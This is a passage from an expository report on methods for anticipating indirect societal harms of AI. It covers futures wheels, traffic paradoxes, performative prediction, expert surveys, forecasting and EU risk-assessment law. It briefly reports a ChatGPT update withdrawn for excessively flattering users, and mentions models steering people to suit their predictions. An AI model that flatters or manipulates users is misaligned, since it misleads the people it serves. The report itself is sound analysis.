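The researchers also interviewed seven specialists in fields such as children's technology, grief and end-of-life care. The specialists found the model's lists broad, and some said they included risks they had never considered. They judged about three quarters of the risks systemic and added 19 of their own, several of them more concrete than any of the model's. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Another rejected the idea that AI toys would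 damage children's social skills across society, because "life will find a way" and people would push back. This objection is also a prediction about adaptation, and a wheel that only works outwards tends to leave out such corrections.

Neither the model nor the 84 participants listed any environmental risks, though both of the specialists who reviewed the toy mentioned electronic waste. Nothing on the published list of 21 chatbot risks concerns electricity, chips or the price of phones. The memory shortage began with the hardware that chatbots run on, and the wheels may have missed it because they started from what a chatbot does for its user. A separate wheel with "companies build many more data centres" in the middle might have led to it.

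The most serious limit is that nobody compared the lists with what happened. Experts rated how plausible and likely each risk seemed, but people in 1900 would have found many of the predictions about the telephone plausible. The study shows that a model can produce chains that experts take seriously, but not that they are right. A better test would be to take a model trained only on text from before some technology spread, have it fill in a wheel, and compare the result with the historical record. Fröhling and colleagues warn that language models tend to rearrange what people have already anticipated.

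### AI as an assistant to a team

Most organisations would use AI to help a team rather than replace it. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, designed an assistant with 28 people in five workshops, then tested it with 54 others in ten more workshops. The teams used futures wheels, empathy maps or unstructured brainstorming, and half of them had the assistant. The structured methods did clearly better than unstructured brainstorming.

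With the assistant, teams working on a companion chatbot listed 48% more benefits, risks and remedies in total. Benefits rose from 29 to 68, while risks rose from 80 to 96. Expert raters found the assisted teams' risks more plausible, probable and severe, but no more novel. The assistant helped much less with a system for allocating donated kidneys, where risks rose only from 42 to 46. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions.

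An early version of the assistant offered ideas unprompted, and participants found it intrusive, even "patronising". They preferred to think of their own ideas first and ask for help when they got stuck. They most liked having the AI sort their notes into groups and find real incidents that resembled their worries. One participant admitted that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

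People who had used the assistant on the chatbot task also felt less anxious, more confident about assessing risks, and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could equally be a warning, since the assistant had shown these people many more benefits and nobody knows whether their new confidence was justified.

Govers and colleagues also observed that people's risks were more systemic and longer-term than the AI's, the opposite of what Fröhling and colleagues found. Different instructions may explain much of this conflict. Govers and colleagues asked for risks specific enough for a developer to fix, while Fröhling and colleagues asked the model for effects on society. People also worked in teams in one study and alone in the other. Govers and colleagues based their observation on reading the workshop results rather than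 on a measurement, so it is the weaker of the two findings. Still, the conflict suggests that neither people nor models are consistently better at anticipating systemic, longer-term risks.

Zhou and colleagues used AI to choose among risks as well as to suggest them. Their program starts with a few roles, such as developer and regulator, and asks a language model who else the system affects. It repeats the question for each new role, links the roles into a network and has the model suggest risks from each point of view. It can then rank each risk by how often the role that suggested it lies on the shortest path between two other roles, on the theory that people who connect separate groups notice things that each group misses. In the chatbot example, a simulated parent suggested that children might rely on the chatbot so much that their social lives suffered.

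Ranking the risks this way gave the highest novelty scores. But Zhou and colleagues scored only risks that matched one human practitioners had already thought of, so the test left out those that might have been the most novel. The parent's worry scored highest for novelty, although the researchers acknowledge that earlier writers had described it.

In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, made futures wheels in 11 teams. Six teams started from risks the program had produced and five from risks that AI practitioners had listed. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring, but the teams with the program's list found more in the second ring (8.7 against 5.2) and the third (7.2 against 5.2). The program's list evidently helped teams trace consequences further. Nobody rated the quality of the extra risks, and 11 teams is a small sample.

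All three studies share a co-author, Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs, so the findings need checking by an independent group.

Earlier tools have even less evidence behind them. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight, all designed for individuals working alone. They include Farsight, which shows people building an AI application a branching diagram of the people it might harm, and AHA!, which generates examples of harm. According to Fröhling and colleagues, tools of this kind tend to favour immediate harms over systemic ones. Companies also sell foresight software with built-in AI, and the European Commission uses one such product. However, Govers and colleagues found no careful evaluation of whether the AI improves the results.

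### Impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried to make researchers do this kind of thinking themselves by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including its possible consequences for society. The following year, the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the 2020 statements, analysed them in 2022, and concluded that such a rule needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

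From the start, researchers had little incentive to look hard for harm, because they wrote the statements after finishing the work, when they wanted it accepted. Many papers also describe a general technique, such as a faster way to train a model, whose social effects depend on products that don't exist yet. A futures wheel is similarly hard to fill in when the event in the middle is vague.

ICML, another large conference, began requiring impact statements in 2024. Its instructions included a ready-made sentence for authors who thought none of their work's consequences needed special mention.

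## Models of adaptation and expert forecasts

Futures wheels and impact statements rely on someone guessing how people will respond to a technology. When people's incentives are simple and known, an analyst can calculate the response instead. The analyst looks for the *equilibrium effect*, the effect of a change once everyone has adapted to it and to one another. This effect can be the opposite of what the first users experience.

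### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers go from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and second on the route through B.

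If one route were faster, some drivers would switch to it, so the drivers split evenly. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the authorities open a link from A to B, so short that it takes no time. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, which is still less than 45. Every driver therefore does best to use both narrow roads, whatever the others do.

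| Route | Before the link | After everyone has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Start–A–End | 20 + 45 = 65 | 40 + 45 = 85 |
| Start–B–End | 45 + 20 = 65 | 45 + 40 = 85 |
| Start–A–B–End | – | 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 |

Nobody goes back to an old route, because that would take 85 minutes. Each driver has chosen the best route available, but together they lose 1,000 hours every morning. It would be a mistake to work out one driver's best route while treating the traffic as fixed. Easley and Kleinberg (2012) point out in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* that people choose routes in congested traffic, so their choices call for game theory.

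The result depends on how many people drive. With 2,000 drivers, the link would cut the trip from 55 minutes to 40. It makes journeys longer only if there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, and above 9,000 it saves no time. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, describe the same pattern in Braess's original example. With six vehicles, the new link raises the travel time of each trip from 83 to 92, but the paradox occurs only when demand is between about 2.6 and 8.9. They also show that the right tolls would lead self-interested drivers to the best overall traffic pattern.

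Evidence from real cities offers some support. Stuttgart built a street to relieve its centre, but congestion got worse, and traffic improved after the city closed the street. Traffic in Seoul improved when a main tunnel closed in 1999, and again after planners demolished a motorway. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and the expected traffic jam did not happen. But Nagurney and Nagurney note that many of these accounts come from the popular press, and that it is hard to control demand on real roads. On Earth Day, for instance, some New Yorkers may have left their cars at home.

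### Navigation apps

Drivers in Braess's calculation know how long every route takes. Navigation apps give real drivers much of that knowledge. Suppose that only people with an app know about the link, and that everyone else stays split between the old routes:

| Share of drivers with the app | Their trip | Everyone else's trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 minutes |
| 10% | 44 minutes | 67 minutes |
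| 50% | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 100% | 80 minutes | – |

A trial with 10% of drivers would show that the app saves its users 21 minutes. Once half the drivers have it, users still save five minutes compared with before, but the other drivers lose ten. Those drivers then have a good reason to install it, and when they do, everyone's trip takes longer than it did before the app.

Navigation apps do affect real traffic. In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed dozens of side streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters down them. Local shopkeepers then complained that customers were staying away, a further indirect effect.

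It is much less clear whether navigation apps make traffic worse overall. They also guide drivers around crashes and onto roads with spare room, and nobody can observe the same city on the same day without them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how an app's advice can defeat itself, because drivers fill a road the app predicts will be clear. This mechanism is plausible, but the explanation does not measure how apps have affected traffic.

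### Models that change their own data

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will be exactly right after people react to it.

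Performative prediction extends this idea to machine learning, where using a model can change the data that its developers later train it on. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise defaults by half a point (the numbers are invented). A model trained on old data predicts 10%. Once the bank uses it to set interest rates, 15% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 20%.

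The model has then reached a *performatively stable point*, and retraining no longer changes it. The formula is:

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

- θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and θₛ for those of the stable model.
- Z is one case, such as a borrower's details and whether they repaid.
- D(θₛ) is the distribution of cases that arises while the stable model is in use.
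- ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly model θ predicts case Z.
- E is the average over cases, and "arg min" picks the θ that makes this average smallest.

In words, no other model would fit the data better, given that people are responding to this one.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank's case, if the loss is the squared error, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2, so the distance halves each round. If each percentage point of predicted risk raised the default rate by more than a percentage point, the predictions would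 keep climbing.

Retraining can also swing back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction. Traffic would behave this way if drivers avoided a road whenever an app predicted a jam and filled it whenever the app predicted clear traffic. An app that learned only from yesterday's traffic would then be wrong every day. The guarantee of convergence also requires a loss function with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks generally don't have.

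A stable point may still be bad. At 20% the bank's predictions are accurate, but its interest rates cause half of the defaults, and the bank cannot tell this from its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

The bank could do better even by its own measure, average squared error, which is 0.16 for its stable model. If it used a model that predicted everyone would repay, it would add no interest, only 10% of borrowers would default, and the error would be 0.10. But if the bank tested that model on its existing data, where 20% default, the error would be 0.20 and the bank would reject it.

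*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which retraining converges to the only stable model, and that model is the worst one available. If people respond weakly enough to the model, the stable and best models are close together. But "best" is defined by the developer's measure of loss, which need not include harm to borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can reduce its errors either by learning what people are like or by *steering* them towards behaviour that suits its model.

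Researchers are still extending the theory. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) applies the idea of stability to a mixture, in which the developer picks one of several models at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) offers ways to find stable points with exponentially fewer deployments and without assuming that people respond smoothly. Fewer deployments would help in practice because each one is a trial on real people. A similar loop occurs when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. The text can degenerate after repeated rounds, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the process.

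### Simulating people one by one

An *agent-based simulation* is a program with many simulated people or firms, each following a rule. The analyst runs it to see the combined effect of their behaviour. The agents can differ, copy their neighbours, learn slowly or go bankrupt, which is hard to represent in a single equation. A simulation also shows what happens before an equilibrium is reached, which matters if, for example, a town's shops close in the meantime.

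The economist Thomas Schelling built a famous early example in 1971, using coins on a board to represent two groups of households. The households were content to be in a local minority and moved only if too few neighbours were like them. The board still ended up sharply segregated, which nobody could have guessed from any one household's preferences.

A simulation can show the consequences of a behavioral rule that the analyst chooses. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated loan applicants, starting from real credit records. They assumed that applicants would change details such as their number of credit lines to look safer, and that the burden of doing so rose with the square of the change. They also assumed that these changes had no effect on whether an applicant repaid, which excludes someone who pays off a card to improve their score and becomes a safer borrower as a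 result. The simulation is a fair test of how retraining behaves under those assumptions, but it isn't evidence that borrowers act this way. Simulations of recommender systems have the same limitation.

Analysts can test a simulation by changing the rule that governs how its simulated people behave and seeing which results hold, or by checking whether it reproduces past events. However, several rules may fit the same events, and there is little historical data on a new technology. Some researchers now use language models to simulate people's behaviour, but this replaces the analyst's assumptions with the model's output, which still has to be checked.

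### The Delphi method

If nobody knows people's incentives well enough to model them, the usual alternative is to ask experts. In a meeting, experts may defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to prevent this by keeping answers anonymous:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons.
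2. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers if they wish, and the organisers repeat the process.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. They held rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The researchers asked the experts which of 24 risks were most severe, who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting.

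For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual, and again assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity:

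| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The ranking means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The estimates that assume precautions are more informative. Even with precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, three of them societal: centralisation of power (11%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and environmental harm (12%). They seem to have thought that ordinary precautions do less to reduce harms that come from the structure of the economy. However, only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm,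 and each had to imagine what the precautions would be.

In a separate question, every expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Over-reliance on AI came eighth on this measure but twentieth on severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale didn't capture.

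The experts still disagreed about a lot after three rounds. On severity, they differed most over how likely a catastrophe was. They mostly agreed about who was extremely vulnerable, but rarely about who was moderately so. Their disagreements about responsibility were partly moral. One expert argued that call centres that adopt chatbots should look after displaced workers, and that chatbot developers have no such duty, just as makers of solar panels don't owe coal miners a living. Another held cloud companies highly responsible because they prioritise large existing customers over small firms.

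The experts also seem to have read the scale differently from one another. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, a rate that would reach the catastrophic level within five years. That view implies a chance near 100%, but the panel's average was 21%.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. They also warn that gradual social changes may be harder to picture at each level of severity than a cyberattack, which could lower the ranking of indirect harms. The study is good evidence of what AI risk specialists believed in late 2025, but nobody can yet tell how accurate they were.

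### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament tests accuracy. Participants give probabilities for questions with fixed dates, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards, often by squared error. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, where zero is perfect.

Forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. A later tournament, funded by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015, identified *superforecasters*, people who consistently predicted better than others. But most of its questions resolved within about a year, so its results give little reason to trust anyone's forecast of society in 2040.

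Forecasters have also had trouble predicting AI progress over shorter periods. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One question can't establish which group forecasts better, but this result shows that the more cautious forecast is not always more accurate.

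AI researchers' forecasts have moved quickly too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys conducted a year apart. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The 69-year gap between those dates might mean that researchers expect employers and institutions to adapt slowly, but its size is hard to interpret because the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

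These questions all concern what AI can do or how much employers will use it. Forecasts of its wider effects have even less of a track record. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters of human-level AI had too few resolved forecasts to check their calibration, meaning whether events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. IDC's phone forecasts, an informal test of an indirect effect, were far off on its size only one year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a panel on AI that includes questions about working hours and electricity, many of which will not resolve until 2030 or later.

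### Why indirect harms make poor questions

Forecasting tournaments and Delphi panels can help rank harms, but only after someone has thought of them. A tournament question needs a measurable outcome and a date for measuring it. "Will fewer than 200 million phones under $200 ship in 2027?" meets both requirements and would have been a valuable question to ask about AI in 2023, but hardly anyone had a reason to write it then.

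Many indirect harms also emerge too slowly to give forecasters useful feedback. If a technology's main effects take 50 years, as they did with American railways, forecasters can't learn from their scores in time to improve. Forecasts of gradual changes, such as friends losing the habit of helping each other, are also hard to score because the changes have no obvious date.

Attribution is harder still. One expert in the Delphi study discussed a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. To count those deaths as harm from the formula, one has to know what would have happened without it. If the alternative had been an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance didn't cover, they might have fared no better.

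Forecasters, including those who predict job losses from automation, also have to decide whether gains offset losses. Another expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, their lost pay would come to $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe on the study's scale, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

One partial solution is to ask forecasters about the steps that could lead to a harm, such as the price of computer memory next June, instead of the harm itself. These questions resolve quickly and don't require anyone to prove what caused the result, but they can still miss the harm.

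Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, because officials who know that an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. A legislature could ask how much households will pay for electricity if data centres pay a higher rate, and how much if they don't. But only one policy will be in force, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

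## Required risk assessments, staged release and monitoring

If nobody can forecast how people will respond to a technology, developers can instead release it, watch what happens and correct mistakes quickly. Software companies already work this way, and European law makes the largest online platforms look for risks at least once a year. This works only if people find harms while they can still do something about them.

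### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is difficult:

1. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its social effects to justify doing so.
2. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that, in his words, "control has become costly and slow".
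3. Control therefore comes too early or too late.

The dilemma holds only if people learn enough to act after the technology has become too difficult to change. Better monitoring would help them learn enough sooner, and more flexible technology would give them longer to make changes.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compared both premises with forty years of experience, mostly in environmental and safety regulation. His *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) points out that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Engineers can estimate what a new kind of factory will burn and emit without knowing how it will change society. The electricity demand of data centres is similar, so the first premise is weak there.

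The first premise is much stronger when the harm depends on people's responses. Parson's examples include the effects of smartphones on driving and on teenagers' social lives. But some responses are regular enough to estimate. When cars use less fuel per mile, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Parson also suggests that responses matter most when a technology has many possible uses and offers a familiar temptation, such as a benefit now that brings harm later, or a private gain that harms other people. An assessor can look for those temptations before release.

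The second premise is also too strong. Americans already owned millions of polluting cars when regulators began to limit emissions, and Parson finds that controls of this kind usually lag behind and then catch up. He adds that catching up is good enough only if nature can recover from the delay. The same caution applies to social harms, because some are hard to reverse. Local newspapers that close, for example, rarely reopen.

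OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly, but also that users may resist. In April it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days, after users noticed that the chatbot had started to flatter them excessively. In August it replaced GPT-4o with a new model, and so many people protested that it soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Removing the model was technically easy both times, but by August people had formed habits and attachments around GPT-4o that were much harder to change than the software.

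### Cheap to reverse, quick to find

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct cheaply, then looking hard for mistakes. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its *control cost*. When this cost is unknown beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because they waste less money if they fail. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, and several competing technologies to one. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and a big data centre has all four.

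Suppose two school districts adopt an AI tutor. The first leases it for a year, keeps its textbooks and tests pupils every term. The second signs a ten-year contract, sells its textbooks and waits for the national exam results. If the tutor turns out to harm learning, the first district finds out within a term and loses at most a year's fee. The second may need several years to notice, and then has to pay to end the contract.

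Collingridge also described a trap he called the *hedging circle*. Energy planners fear a shortage, so they build enough power stations for a generous forecast of demand. People then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast seem right. A utility that builds for the most optimistic forecast of AI demand could make the same mistake.

His remedy has drawbacks. Small, flexible systems give up economies of scale, and a company that moves cautiously may lose customers to one that doesn't. The remedy also works better for a single buyer than for a shared system, because decisions that are each easy to reverse can have a combined effect that isn't. Any firm that stops training junior staff can start again next year, but if a whole industry stops for ten years, nobody can quickly supply the experienced workers it will lack.

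Finding errors quickly also requires critics who have no stake in the answer. When one expert or company dominates the evidence, other people take longer to discover errors in it. Genus and Stirling mention that researchers call this the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

### Assessments under the Digital Services Act

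The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires the companies that run them to assess the systemic risks arising from the design, functioning and use of their services, both every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the companies must publish the results.

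The Act lists four groups of systemic risk:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing

This list covers some indirect harms, such as the effect on public debate if a platform's ranking rewards insults and politicians become ruder as a result. It would not cover a rise in the price of phones.

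The duty to assess a feature before launch can work quickly. In April 2024 TikTok began to reward users in France and Spain for watching videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. The European Commission opened an investigation, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days, before many people had come to depend on them. It later promised not to bring them back in the EU.

The yearly assessments are less impressive. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, summarised those of 25 services. Much of the summary is about people who abuse a platform, such as scammers, traffickers and sellers of fake goods. The clearest examples of people adapting to a platform came from outside groups. Some warned that creators who live on advertising income may avoid certain subjects for fear of losing it, and that payments give parents a reason to post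 videos of their children. The Board describes risks without judging whether any company complied with the law. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically.

*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the legal advocacy group ECNL, covers risk assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL found that each report ran to more than 100 pages but lacked the details needed to check it. For example, TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without explaining how it had judged severity or likelihood.

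Some of the numbers that platforms did publish prove little. X reported that users had appealed about 2% of the labels that restrict a post's reach, and that 1% of those appeals had succeeded. It concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, that would be 200 appeals and two reversals, which doesn't show whether the other 9,800 labels were correct. TikTok reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate, yet it restored about 43% of the posts whose removal users appealed. Both figures could be right, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, but ECNL fairly criticizes TikTok for not trying to reconcile them.

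Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examines the reports that seven services published in November 2025. The two groups, which campaign for civil liberties and democracy, found that the companies mainly blamed "bad actors" and treated their own ranking systems as neutral. The reports gave no baseline measurements or estimates of what would have happened without each safeguard. LinkedIn did consider whether its design might make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional focus kept the risk down. According to PYMNTS, a review by Tech Policy Press also found surprisingly little new discussion of generative AI's risks as a whole, except from Google.

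These reviewers want stricter regulation, but anyone can check whether a report contains a baseline. The omissions matter especially for indirect harm, because adaptation happens over time and can't be detected without a starting point. Szymielewicz and Głowacka (2023) had asked for suitable data in *Fixing Recommender Systems* before the companies submitted their first assessments. They wanted to know how few users produce 10, 20 or 30% of all interactions, and whether people stay as long when they choose a chronological feed.

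The audits can't fill this gap. An auditor examines whether a company has met each legal duty and gives a positive or negative opinion, sometimes with comments. The company then has a month to say how it will respond to any recommendations. An assessment could pass its audit and still miss the most important harm. Even so, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) rightly calls the first round an important step towards transparency. Before 2024, outsiders had no such reports to criticise.

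### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense. It means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU and can spread widely. Companies that make such models must assess and reduce these risks.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These risks mainly involve misuse or models that behave in ways their makers didn't want, so they mostly exclude indirect harms.

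Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, so a company could assess indirect harms under this heading. But the company largely decides which of these risks its model poses. The memory shortage probably wouldn't qualify, because it comes from how many chips data centres buy, not from what a particular model can do.

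The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, which helps when a model malfunctions. But when harm builds up through millions of ordinary purchases, there is no single incident to report.

### Systems that adapt to people

Both laws assume that a company can assess a system's effects before they happen. In *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, Matias and Wright (2022) doubt that anyone can yet do this reliably for software that keeps learning from people while they adjust to it. Testing the software or the people separately misses the effects of their interaction.

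In 2012, after pressure from mental health groups, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted eating disorders and self-harm. The people who posted it adapted, and their content became more popular. The campaigners had unknowingly pushed Instagram towards a safety measure that made the platform more dangerous for young users.

Chicago police used a list that ranked people by their risk of involvement in violence. In Matias and Wright's account, police contact raised a person's priority, which led to more police contact. One man got onto the list after he was injured in a drive-by shooting, and immigration agents later detained him.

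Few people would have predicted that Instagram's restrictions would backfire, but the feedback loop in Chicago was fairly easy to foresee from the list's design, even if nobody could have calculated the size of its effect. Although Matias and Wright are right that current methods can't predict reliably, an assessor can sometimes work out the direction of a loop's effect, and that may be enough to justify a safeguard.

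Matias and Wright discuss several safeguards. Developers can test a recommendation system on simulated readers, though the result depends on how realistic those readers are. Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices move too violently. These help because a crash takes minutes and a pause does little harm. A circuit breaker would work less well for a gradual loss of friendships or skills, which has no sudden change to trigger it and doesn't reverse when someone switches off the software. Matias and Wright also recommend field experiments, with public consent and as few participants as possible.

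### Why a 1% trial misses indirect effects

Companies often use a *staged release*, in which they give a new feature to 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and release it more widely if the results look good. This is an easy way to find software faults and features that people dislike, but it can lead to wrong conclusions about indirect effects.

The navigation app in the Braess example shows how, if only 1% of drivers have it at first.

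| Share of drivers with the app | Their trip | Everyone else's trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 minutes |
| 1% | 40.4 minutes | 65.2 minutes |
| 100% | 80 minutes | – |

Write T₁(s) for the average trip of people with the app when a share s of drivers has it, and T₀(s) for the trip of people without it. A trial on 1% of drivers measures

T₁(0.01) − T₀(0.01) = 40.4 − 65.2 = −24.8 minutes.

The town needs to know

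T₁(1) − T₀(0) = 80 − 65 = +15 minutes.

The trial finds a saving of almost 25 minutes, but a full release makes everyone 15 minutes slower. Statisticians call the cause *interference*, which means that the effect on one person depends on who else has the product. A bigger sample of drivers wouldn't help, because the trial accurately measures the effect of giving the product to some drivers, not the effect of giving it to all of them.

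Content creators also respond to scale. Suppose a video platform tries a ranking rule that doubles the audience for angry videos, and tests it on 1% of users. A creator with 10,000 viewers has about 100 in the trial, so an angry video reaches 10,100 people instead of 10,000, and nobody changes their style for that. After a full release it reaches 20,000, and many creators will change their style. The trial therefore shows how viewers react to existing videos in a new order, but not how they react to the videos creators will make in response to the rule. Szymielewicz and Głowacka note that European political parties complained of this pressure after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

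Competitors and institutions also wait to respond until a product is widely used. A rival has little reason to copy a feature that hardly anyone has, and a university won't redesign its exams when only one student in a hundred has a chatbot.

Staged release still gives researchers time to find problems. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over nine months so that researchers could look for misuse before the largest version came out. But each stage reveals only the responses that are worthwhile at that scale, and the largest adaptations may start after the last stage.

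The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that risk assessments include combined results from platforms' product experiments. These would give outsiders valuable evidence about users' immediate responses, though they wouldn't show how other people respond.

### Randomising whole regions

One solution is to give the product to everyone in some randomly chosen towns or regions and to nobody in the others. Local shops, schools and employers then have a reason to adapt, and researchers can compare whole communities.

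The economists Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used a version of this method in a 2013 study of help for young, educated job seekers in France. Across 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of eligible people offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains soon faded, and they came partly from displacing other job seekers in the same area. An ordinary trial would have included the displaced job seekers in its comparison group, making the programme look better than it was.

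The method needs many regions. Suppose a company gives an AI news service to ten regions and withholds it from ten others, and newspaper sales normally change at different rates from region to region, with a standard deviation of five percentage points (the numbers are invented). The standard error of the comparison is 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 2.2 points. The effect would have to be about six points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A million readers in each region wouldn't change this, because the method compares regions and there are only 20.

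Comparing regions also misses effects that spread between them. If AI use in ten of 20 regions raised the world price of memory chips, phones would cost more in all 20, and the comparison would find no effect. National lawmakers, large publishers and global suppliers respond to the whole market. Some responses also take longer than any trial a company would run. If a region's employers stopped hiring trainees, the shortage of experienced staff would appear years later.

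Regional trials would also require companies to withhold a popular product from half the regions, though people there could probably still get a rival product. These trials are therefore most useful for local effects that appear within a year or two, such as changes in traffic, school results or shop closures.

### Monitoring after release

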